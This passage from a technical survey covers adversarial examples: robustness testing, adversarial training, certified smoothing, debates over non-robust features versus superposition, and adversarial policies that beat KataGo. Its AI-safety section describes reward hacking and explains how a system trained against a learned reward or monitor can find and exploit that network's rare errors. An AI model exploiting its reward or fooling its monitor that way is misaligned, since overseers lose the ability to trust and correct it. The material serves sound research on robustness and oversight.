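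Passing an adaptive test does not prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the random-unit detector was adaptive, and if they had stopped there, they would have judged the detector fairly robust. The result depends on how hard the tester tries, and designers have little reason to try very hard to break their own defence. Outsiders may also find thorough testing difficult, since seven of the ten detectors had no published code and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

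### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The defence that kept its 47% came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by writing down what a robust network would have to achieve. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. They replaced each image's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the limit ε:

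minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + r, y), over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The attacker solves the inner maximum and the defender the outer minimum. If the result is close to zero, the network classifies nearly every image correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Goodfellow's one-step training of 2014 roughly approximates this formula by using a single gradient step to estimate the maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, a network trained this way learned to handle the images that one step produces but had no defence against stronger attacks.

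They therefore approximated the maximum with several smaller steps, a procedure called projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8 brightness steps, each round of training runs as follows:

1. Take a training image and shift every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8.
2. Compute the input gradient, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, bring it back to the limit.
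4. Repeat the second and third steps until the image has moved seven times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the image that results.

Training this way takes roughly eight times as much computation, because each weight update needs seven extra passes through the network. It also requires a bigger network. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the ordinary task.

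The formula guarantees safety only if the inner loop finds the maximum loss, and seven steps on a very uneven surface might easily miss it. To see how much the result varied, Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, and none reached a loss far above the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though a much more harmful perturbation could still exist where following gradients wouldn't find it.

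Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training, so its error rate on them more than doubled. Under attack, its accuracy was 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after twenty. Accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, and examples made for a separately trained copy did less damage than direct attacks, as expected of a network whose gradient is intact. The team also published their code and invited others to break the network. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy was 98.8% on ordinary digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

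### Guarantees within a radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the network's answer, so there is no need to guess how good the attacker is. Networks with a small Lipschitz constant are one example. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for a network of any design. This made randomized smoothing the only certified method at the time that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

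The idea is to take a vote. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, runs them all through the network and returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. A class that won by a wide margin in the old cloud must then also win in the new one. If the noise has a standard deviation σ on each pixel value, the top class wins a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, the answer can't change for any perturbation with an L2 length below

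R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because in the worst case the network is linear and its flat boundary lies exactly at that distance.

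The guarantee has a small chance of failing, because the system estimates the shares from a finite number of copies. The user chooses how small that chance is, and a smaller one requires more copies. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right, so Cohen and colleagues report the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the answer is both correct and provably constant. This was 49% within a radius of 0.5, 19% within 2 and 12% within 3. More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 67% at the lowest noise level to 44% at the highest.

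These radii are small. A perturbation of length 1 can change a thousand pixel values by 8 brightness steps each. The perturbations that Szegedy's team used to fool AlexNet had a length of about 2.5, and at that size the proof would have covered fewer than one photograph in five. Changing every value of such a photograph by 4 brightness steps, the usual limit in ImageNet tests of adversarial training, gives a length of about 6.

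### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most comparisons of defences now rely on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the scores of RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models with those of ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset.

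| Dataset and limit | Under attack | Ordinary images | Best undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness steps | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from about 46% with Mądry's network to 75% seven years later, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary images shrank. But an attacker can still fool the best network on a quarter of the images with changes that few people would notice. Bunzel complains that papers on defences rarely report what the same network would achieve without the defence. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, the robust models lose an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

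All three leaders date from 2024 and add the same technique, MeanSparse, to adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes it as a filter inserted before each nonlinear function in a trained network. The filter blocks small variations of an activation around its usual value and lets larger ones through, so that an attacker can no longer add up many slight changes. Like the rounding step in the two-pixel example, the filter has no gradient where it blocks variations, which is a reason to test it with a determined adaptive attack. But hidden gradients are unlikely to account for most of the 75%, because the gain over plain adversarial training is small and one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients.

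A fixed set of attacks makes scores comparable and saves researchers from inventing a new attack for each defence, but it can't adapt to a defence that its makers didn't foresee. It also tests one norm at a time. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated system that first checks for hidden gradients and then attacks under three norms, on the grounds that testing under a single norm can miss a model's worst failures.

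More computing power alone probably won't close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves to the results of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The estimate assumes the methods of 2024, so a better method could make it irrelevant. The study also found that people label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the other 10% had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score would therefore mean mislabelling those images, so the remaining gap is closer to 15 percentage points than 25.

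Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The methods may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on to language models, and Rando and colleagues give reasons to believe both. Two of them, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have spent years breaking other people's defences. They write that many evaluations still lack rigour even for small perturbations of images, where automated attacks can follow a gradient and find worse cases than people do. With language models, the strongest attacks often come from people working by hand. They claim in the title of the version published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 that this newer research "Is Not Making Any Progress".

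## What the perturbations reveal about the features networks learn

Szegedy reportedly changed the pixels of photographs to find out what a network had learned about objects such as ships and aeroplanes, but the changes looked like faint noise. For the next few years, most explanations treated this noise as a fault that a better network would not have. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT argued that the noise did show what networks had learned. According to the paper, photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the photographs' labels. Networks learn these patterns because they are useful, and adversarial perturbations change them.

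Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any rule f that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its average over the dataset is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

average of [ min y · f(x + r), over all permitted r ] > 0.

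Suppose a measure of ear shape is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.1. A dog still measures at least 0.9, so ear shape is a robust feature. Suppose also that a faint texture measures +0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats. The same shift can take a dog to −0.08, which is a change from 1 to −4 when the texture is rescaled to match the ear measure. The texture is a non-robust feature, useful on ordinary images but easy to reverse. Either feature alone classifies every ordinary image correctly, so nothing in ordinary training favors ear shape.

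### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations matched the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
4. Label the image with the wrong class and add it to a new training set.
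5. Train a second network from scratch on the new set, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about 2 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. If the perturbations exploited quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing from them that helps it recognise real objects.

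The wrong class was random in one version and depended on the true class in the other, where every dog might be labeled a frog, for example. The second version is the harder test because the visible content of the pictures is consistently misleading, so a network that learned from the shapes of the dogs would call every dog in the test set a frog.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
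|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 11% of the time on the simplified ImageNet, which has nine broad classes. The second network had never trained on a correctly labelled picture, yet it recognised ordinary ones far more often than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about real frogs and dogs.

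This also suggests why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

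They ran the converse experiment too, removing the non-robust features from a dataset. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activation vector for both, by minimising

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖.

The new image x′ took the label of x. Patterns that the robust network ignored still came from the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label. A network trained on these images, without adversarial examples, was noticeably harder to fool. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

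Filtering the data evidently helps against weak attacks but is no substitute for adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that ordinary training on the filtered images gave 2.0% accuracy against attacks of up to 8 brightness steps, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. These attacks can be more than three times as long as those in the relabelling experiment.

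### Replications and objections

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report no failed attempts to reproduce the results. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment and got it to work, so the disagreement was about what the results meant.

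Goh suspected that some ordinary, visible information had leaked into the perturbations. Nudging a picture towards "frog" may make it slightly greener, and a network could learn from thousands of such nudges that frogs are green. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features was trained on the randomly relabelled images and classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak may be more serious than Goh implies. When trained on the images with fixed wrong labels, however, the same classifier scored only 6.8%, which is below chance, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%. The MIT group replied that it had designed the fixed version to control for leakage.

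Eric Wallace showed that the perturbations weren't needed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), a network trained only briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, labelled the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace concluded that both experiments are forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, since even wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them.

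Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the result but thought it supported their case. They argued that a second network can learn something useful from the first network's mistakes only if the first was using useful features. For example, if the first network calls a horse on grass a frog, the second can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is useful on real images. This argument seems right, but it means that learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the features are invisible, since a green background is easy to see. The evidence for invisibility is the small size of the perturbations and Goh's failure to find a leak in the fixed version.

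In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised the most important objection, that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He designed an attack in which each step pushed a target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks towards the right one. These perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations of the same size. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new perturbations, the second network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly. It had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, as one would expect if the perturbations taught it nothing.

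Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features. It contained all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can separate black from white even if every pixel changes by 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the images, but with further training, memorising the wrong labels made it fragile. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its prediction on almost every test image.

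The MIT group replied that it had argued that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. This is much narrower than the original paper's title, and the group said it had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs. It also pointed out that Nakkiran's bugs don't transfer between networks, which fits its view that transfer comes from shared features.

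Nakkiran reported figures for standard attacks, which the replies discuss only briefly. With perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps, the second network gave the correct answer on 23.7% of ordinary images and the answer suggested by the misleading visible content on 40.4%. With perturbations limited by their L2 length, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The MIT group reported that networks in its own experiment learned more from the non-robust features. How much a network relies on each kind of information therefore seems to depend on how the researcher makes the perturbations.

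*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later objected that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled images. If non-robust features were as informative as ears and tails, they should also help networks that learn without labels. The objection doesn't affect the relabelling result, but it counts against describing non-robust features as a hidden part of what makes an animal a dog.

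### Perturbing a robust network

If an ordinary network's answers depend partly on faint patterns, a network trained to ignore those patterns should take more visible changes to fool. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, mostly from the same MIT group, reported this in 2019. When they ran the usual attack on adversarially trained networks and allowed large perturbations, the altered pictures began to look like the attack's target class. The input gradients, which look like noise in an ordinary network, followed the outlines of the object.

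Two more papers that year used the effect to make pictures. Logan Engstrom and colleagues changed pixels directly to maximise the activations of a robust network's units, and got recognisable shapes without penalising unnatural images. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a single robust classifier to generate photographs, fill in missing parts and turn horses into zebras. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) shows something similar for medical images. It compares maps of the pixels that mattered most to two networks trained on scans of organs. The robust network's map is more anatomically meaningful, whereas the non-robust features look like noise.

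Szegedy reportedly expected this originally. By that account, his method was sound, and the result surprised him because ordinary networks use information that people don't.

Ilyas and colleagues show why adversarial training has this effect by mathematically analysing a simplified case. In an example with two-pixel images, the first pixel averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The difference between the classes is ten times smaller in the second pixel, but the noise is also ten times weaker, so the pixels are equally informative. The best ordinary classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. For a typical class A image, (1, 0.1), the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the classes is (−0.02, −0.20). Nearly all of this change is in the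 second pixel, and the image still looks like class A.

Adversarial training has the same effect as replacing each variance v with

v/2 + s + √(sv + v²/4),

where s is larger for stronger attacks. With s = 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is now (−0.62, −0.54). It is four times as long, and it moves the first pixel more than halfway to the midpoint between the classes, where anyone could see it. The price is that accuracy on ordinary images falls from 92% to 86%, because the classifier now makes less use of the second pixel.

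If an ordinary network relies on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that shows only visible patterns is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues make this criticism of methods that force explanations to look sensible. For example, the constraint that made Google's 2015 pictures of bananas and dumbbells recognisable probably also removed patterns that the network was using. To get explanations that are both accurate and understandable, researchers have to change how they train the network as well as how they examine it.

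### Interference between overlapping features

A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores its features. In superposition, features have overlapping directions, so activating one slightly activates others. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that an attacker could exploit this interference.

Suppose a network's direction for "ostrich" has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with the direction for each of 400 unrelated features. In an ordinary photograph, few of these features are present, and they have little effect on the ostrich reading. An attacker can add 0.05 of every feature with a positive overlap and subtract 0.05 of every feature with a negative one. This raises the ostrich reading by 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2, twice what the ostrich feature would produce at full strength, even though the attacker added none of that feature.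 The linear explanation of 2014 uses the same arithmetic with pixels instead of features.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a very small network that compresses a list of numbers, each standing for a feature, into fewer hidden units and then reconstructs the list. When most of the numbers are usually zero, the network stores more features than it has units, which is called superposition. The researchers changed the inputs by a tenth of their average length, in whatever way most damaged the reconstruction. As superposition formed, the network's vulnerability to these changes more than tripled, closely following the number of features per unit. The researchers were still "hesitant to speculate" about how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

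Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and proposed that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 of these small networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied how often the features were present. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The effect also ran in the other direction, because adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced their superposition.

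In real networks, nobody can adjust superposition directly or count the features exactly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust a network was, the more accurately an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features could reconstruct its activations. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that robust networks have less superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation.

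They also counted the active features on 100,000 images. In the last group of layers, an average of 126 features were active on ordinary images and 351 on images altered by a multi-step attack. This increase fits the idea that the attack works by switching on many interfering features. (An earlier version of the paper exaggerated the increases because of a plotting error.) But the fast gradient sign method, which also fools most undefended networks, raised the average only to 128, so an attack can succeed without widespread extra activation in the late layers.

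### Predicting the perturbation

A stronger test is to calculate the perturbation from the arrangement of the features and then check whether attacks find the same one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did this for a two-layer linear network that has to squeeze evidence about many classes through a few hidden units. If W is the first layer's weight matrix and w₁ and w₂ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes, the best perturbation for changing class 1 into class 2 is proportional to

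Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁).

An input unrelated to either class still receives part of the perturbation if its direction overlaps with the difference between w₂ and w₁. The perturbations from multi-step attacks matched this pattern almost exactly. With 90 classes and 30 hidden units, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual perturbations was 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. Random directions scored 0. When there were as many hidden units as classes, the network kept the classes separate, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

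The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were unrelated to each other, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Different networks may therefore share the same interference, because the data determines which features overlap.

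Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers trained to classify images, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. They used the output weights to predict how much each attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car, for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 with light weight decay and 0.79 with heavy weight decay, which left the activations varying in only about six directions.

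The correlation is therefore strongest in heavily compressed networks. The two-dimensional version classified 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Attacks also succeeded on the less compressed networks, where interference between classes at the output explained little of the attacks' structure. Features could still interfere in earlier layers, but the main experiments did not measure this. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary, a more cautious position than Gorton and Lewis's.

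### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training doesn't reduce superposition everywhere, as would be expected if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features in each layer, which is 100 if a hundred features share the activity equally and lower if a few dominate. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised this number up to twofold. On tasks with ten classes, the number could fall by 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the increase disappeared.

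They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some. This might reconcile their results with Gorton and Lewis's, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes take up far more of a ResNet-18's capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But the two teams also measured different things, one reconstruction error and the other the spread of activity, and neither measure counts features directly.

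The two explanations might also be parts of a single explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave the same kind of small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings tested. In two of these settings, ordinary training dropped none. On this account, adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves the network with fewer features to store and less need to overlap them.

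The experiment's design makes that outcome hard to avoid. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the whole input. In the sparsest setting, the attack was roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so dropping features that an attacker could overwhelm so easily was an obvious solution. The experiment shows that the two explanations are compatible, but researchers still have to find the same sequence of events in a network trained on photographs.

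### Effects on people

Both explanations leave open whether the patterns are invisible to people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled several ImageNet networks at once and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on control pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which is equally strong but not aligned with the picture. But the changes were as large as 32 brightness steps, which people can see given time to look.

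In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues ran a test without the time limit. They showed people two versions of one photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps. A picture of a vase still looked like a vase to them, so they were not fooled in the way that networks are.

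These results weaken Goodfellow's argument that human brains don't share the weakness, since people seem to share it to a very small degree. They also suggest that "invisible" is too strong a word for at least some non-robust features, because a person may be slightly sensitive to a pattern without being able to point to it. The perturbations in both studies came from attacks on several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. Testing people on Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't transfer between networks, would be a useful comparison. If those had no effect on people, that would be further evidence that only some adversarial examples carry information about the object.

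### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The two accounts agree on many of the observations, partly because each can adopt the other's explanation of transfer.

| Observation | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations look like noise | Useful patterns need not mean anything to people | The attack activates many unrelated features |
| Perturbations transfer | Networks learn the same patterns from similar data | Similar data leads to similar overlaps |
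| Robust networks are less accurate | They give up useful patterns | They store fewer features |
| Networks learn from perturbed images with wrong labels | Predicted directly | Possible if interfering features are themselves useful |
| Some perturbations do not transfer | Not explained | Possible if some overlaps are accidents of one network |
| Linear digit classifiers are easy to fool | Explained | Not explained |

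Szegedy's linear classifiers pose the clearest problem for the view that superposition is the primary cause. They had no hidden layer where features could be crowded together, yet the 2013 search fooled them too. Nakkiran's black and white squares pose a problem for the feature account, because the data contained no fragile features to learn.

The relabelling experiment favours the feature account, which motivated it. Gorton and Lewis proposed afterwards that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this explanation. The filtered dataset is weaker evidence for the feature account. Removing fragile patterns from the images also leaves a network with fewer features to store, so both accounts predict that the network will be harder to fool.

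A better test would change how a network stores features while keeping its training photographs the same. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer. If so, a network that stores the same features without overlap should resist attacks much better. If the weakness comes from the photographs, removing the overlap should make little difference.

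The original InceptionV1 and Cammarata's improved version, whose last-layer units are far easier to interpret, may be suitable for testing whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Researchers could attack both networks with the same methods and compare how large the perturbations have to be. They would also have to measure the interference between features, because features can still overlap in a network whose units are easy to interpret. If the improved network had much less interference but was just as easy to fool, superposition could hardly be the main cause.

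## From image classifiers to game players and language models: the place in AI safety

Researchers concerned with AI safety took up adversarial examples in 2016 because developers sometimes use one neural network to judge what another system does. If the judging network makes mistakes on unusual inputs, the system it judges may learn to produce those inputs. This concern applies whether non-robust features or superposition cause adversarial examples.

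### Learned rewards and monitors as targets

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems that researchers could study with existing systems. The paper, by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that talk of superintelligent machines had made the debate needlessly speculative.

One of the five is reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training strengthens whatever leads to a high score, called the reward. Sometimes the system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. Many goals are too abstract for a formula, so designers may have to train a network to calculate the reward. Amodei and colleagues warned that such a network can be vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples".

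Suppose the robot can choose among a million plans. A learned reward scores almost all of them correctly, between 0 and 10, but gives ten useless plans a score of 50. If the designers check 10,000 plans at random, they have a 90% chance of finding none of the ten. The average error across all plans is only 0.0005 points. But a robot that picks the plan with the highest reward will always pick a useless one.

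The same reasoning applies to a monitor, a network that flags dangerous behaviour by another system. Its average error rate is measured only on the behaviour in its test set. If someone tries many ways to get past the monitor, or if training rewards the other system for not being flagged, the monitor's rare errors matter most.

The argument depends on whether the search can reach the errors. Szegedy's search could set every pixel directly, but a robot can change what its camera records only by acting in the world, and perhaps no action produces the faint pattern that would fool the reward network. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as one remedy but noted that it could address only some kinds of reward hacking. A robot can also hack its reward by closing its eyes, which doesn't require an error in any network.

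In December 2016, Goodfellow and Papernot introduced a blog on the security of machine learning with *Breaking things is easy* (2016). They thought machine learning had reached the point where it works but breaks easily. Two months later, they and four co-authors published OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which calls adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety". Adversarial examples showed that simple existing algorithms already behaved in ways nobody intended, so researchers could start work on AI safety at once, even though people usually associated the field with controlling future systems far more intelligent than humans.

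The post also reported that the problem extended beyond classifiers. *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) had just shown that small changes to the raw input could make systems trained by reinforcement learning play much worse. In the video game Pong, for example, such a change could make the paddle move down when it should have moved up. That May, *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017) described the latest attacks for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Krakovna found the implications for self-driving cars disturbing.

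The danger in the OpenAI post comes from a hostile person, whereas in the 2016 paper it comes from the system's own training. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues connected the two. They discussed attackers under robustness and learned goals under alignment, but pointed out that an agent trained to maximise a learned reward has the same incentive as an attacker to find errors in that reward. They concluded that learned rewards must withstand adversarial inputs, and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes. They also advised researchers not to concentrate too much on small perturbations, the restriction that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised in 2018.

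### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested the hope that better systems would have fewer exploitable errors. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any human and learned by playing against itself. Any weakness that its opponent found during training should have made it lose games.

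KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

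1. Start with a network that has random weights.
2. Play games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies.
3. Train only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search.

The adversary could run positions through KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It could make only legal moves, so an ordinary opponent could trigger any error it exploited.

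The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality, because KataGo passed too early and ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

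They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and this one exposed a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

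The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beats a Go program that beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. It therefore can't be winning simply because it is a stronger player.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

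One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs. The adversary itself did poorly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, winning 6.1% and 3.5% of games respectively.

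Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that only one had a complete ring. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few channels (groups of units that share weights) of the 26th. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels, so part of the weakness may lie in a small, identifiable part of the network.

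### Three attempts at a robust Go program

Beginners can learn to avoid this weakness after a short explanation, but extra training did not remove it from KataGo. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the updated KataGo, however, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

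Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, for nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails for large rings. The table shows results for adversaries trained against each version.

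| Version of the program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

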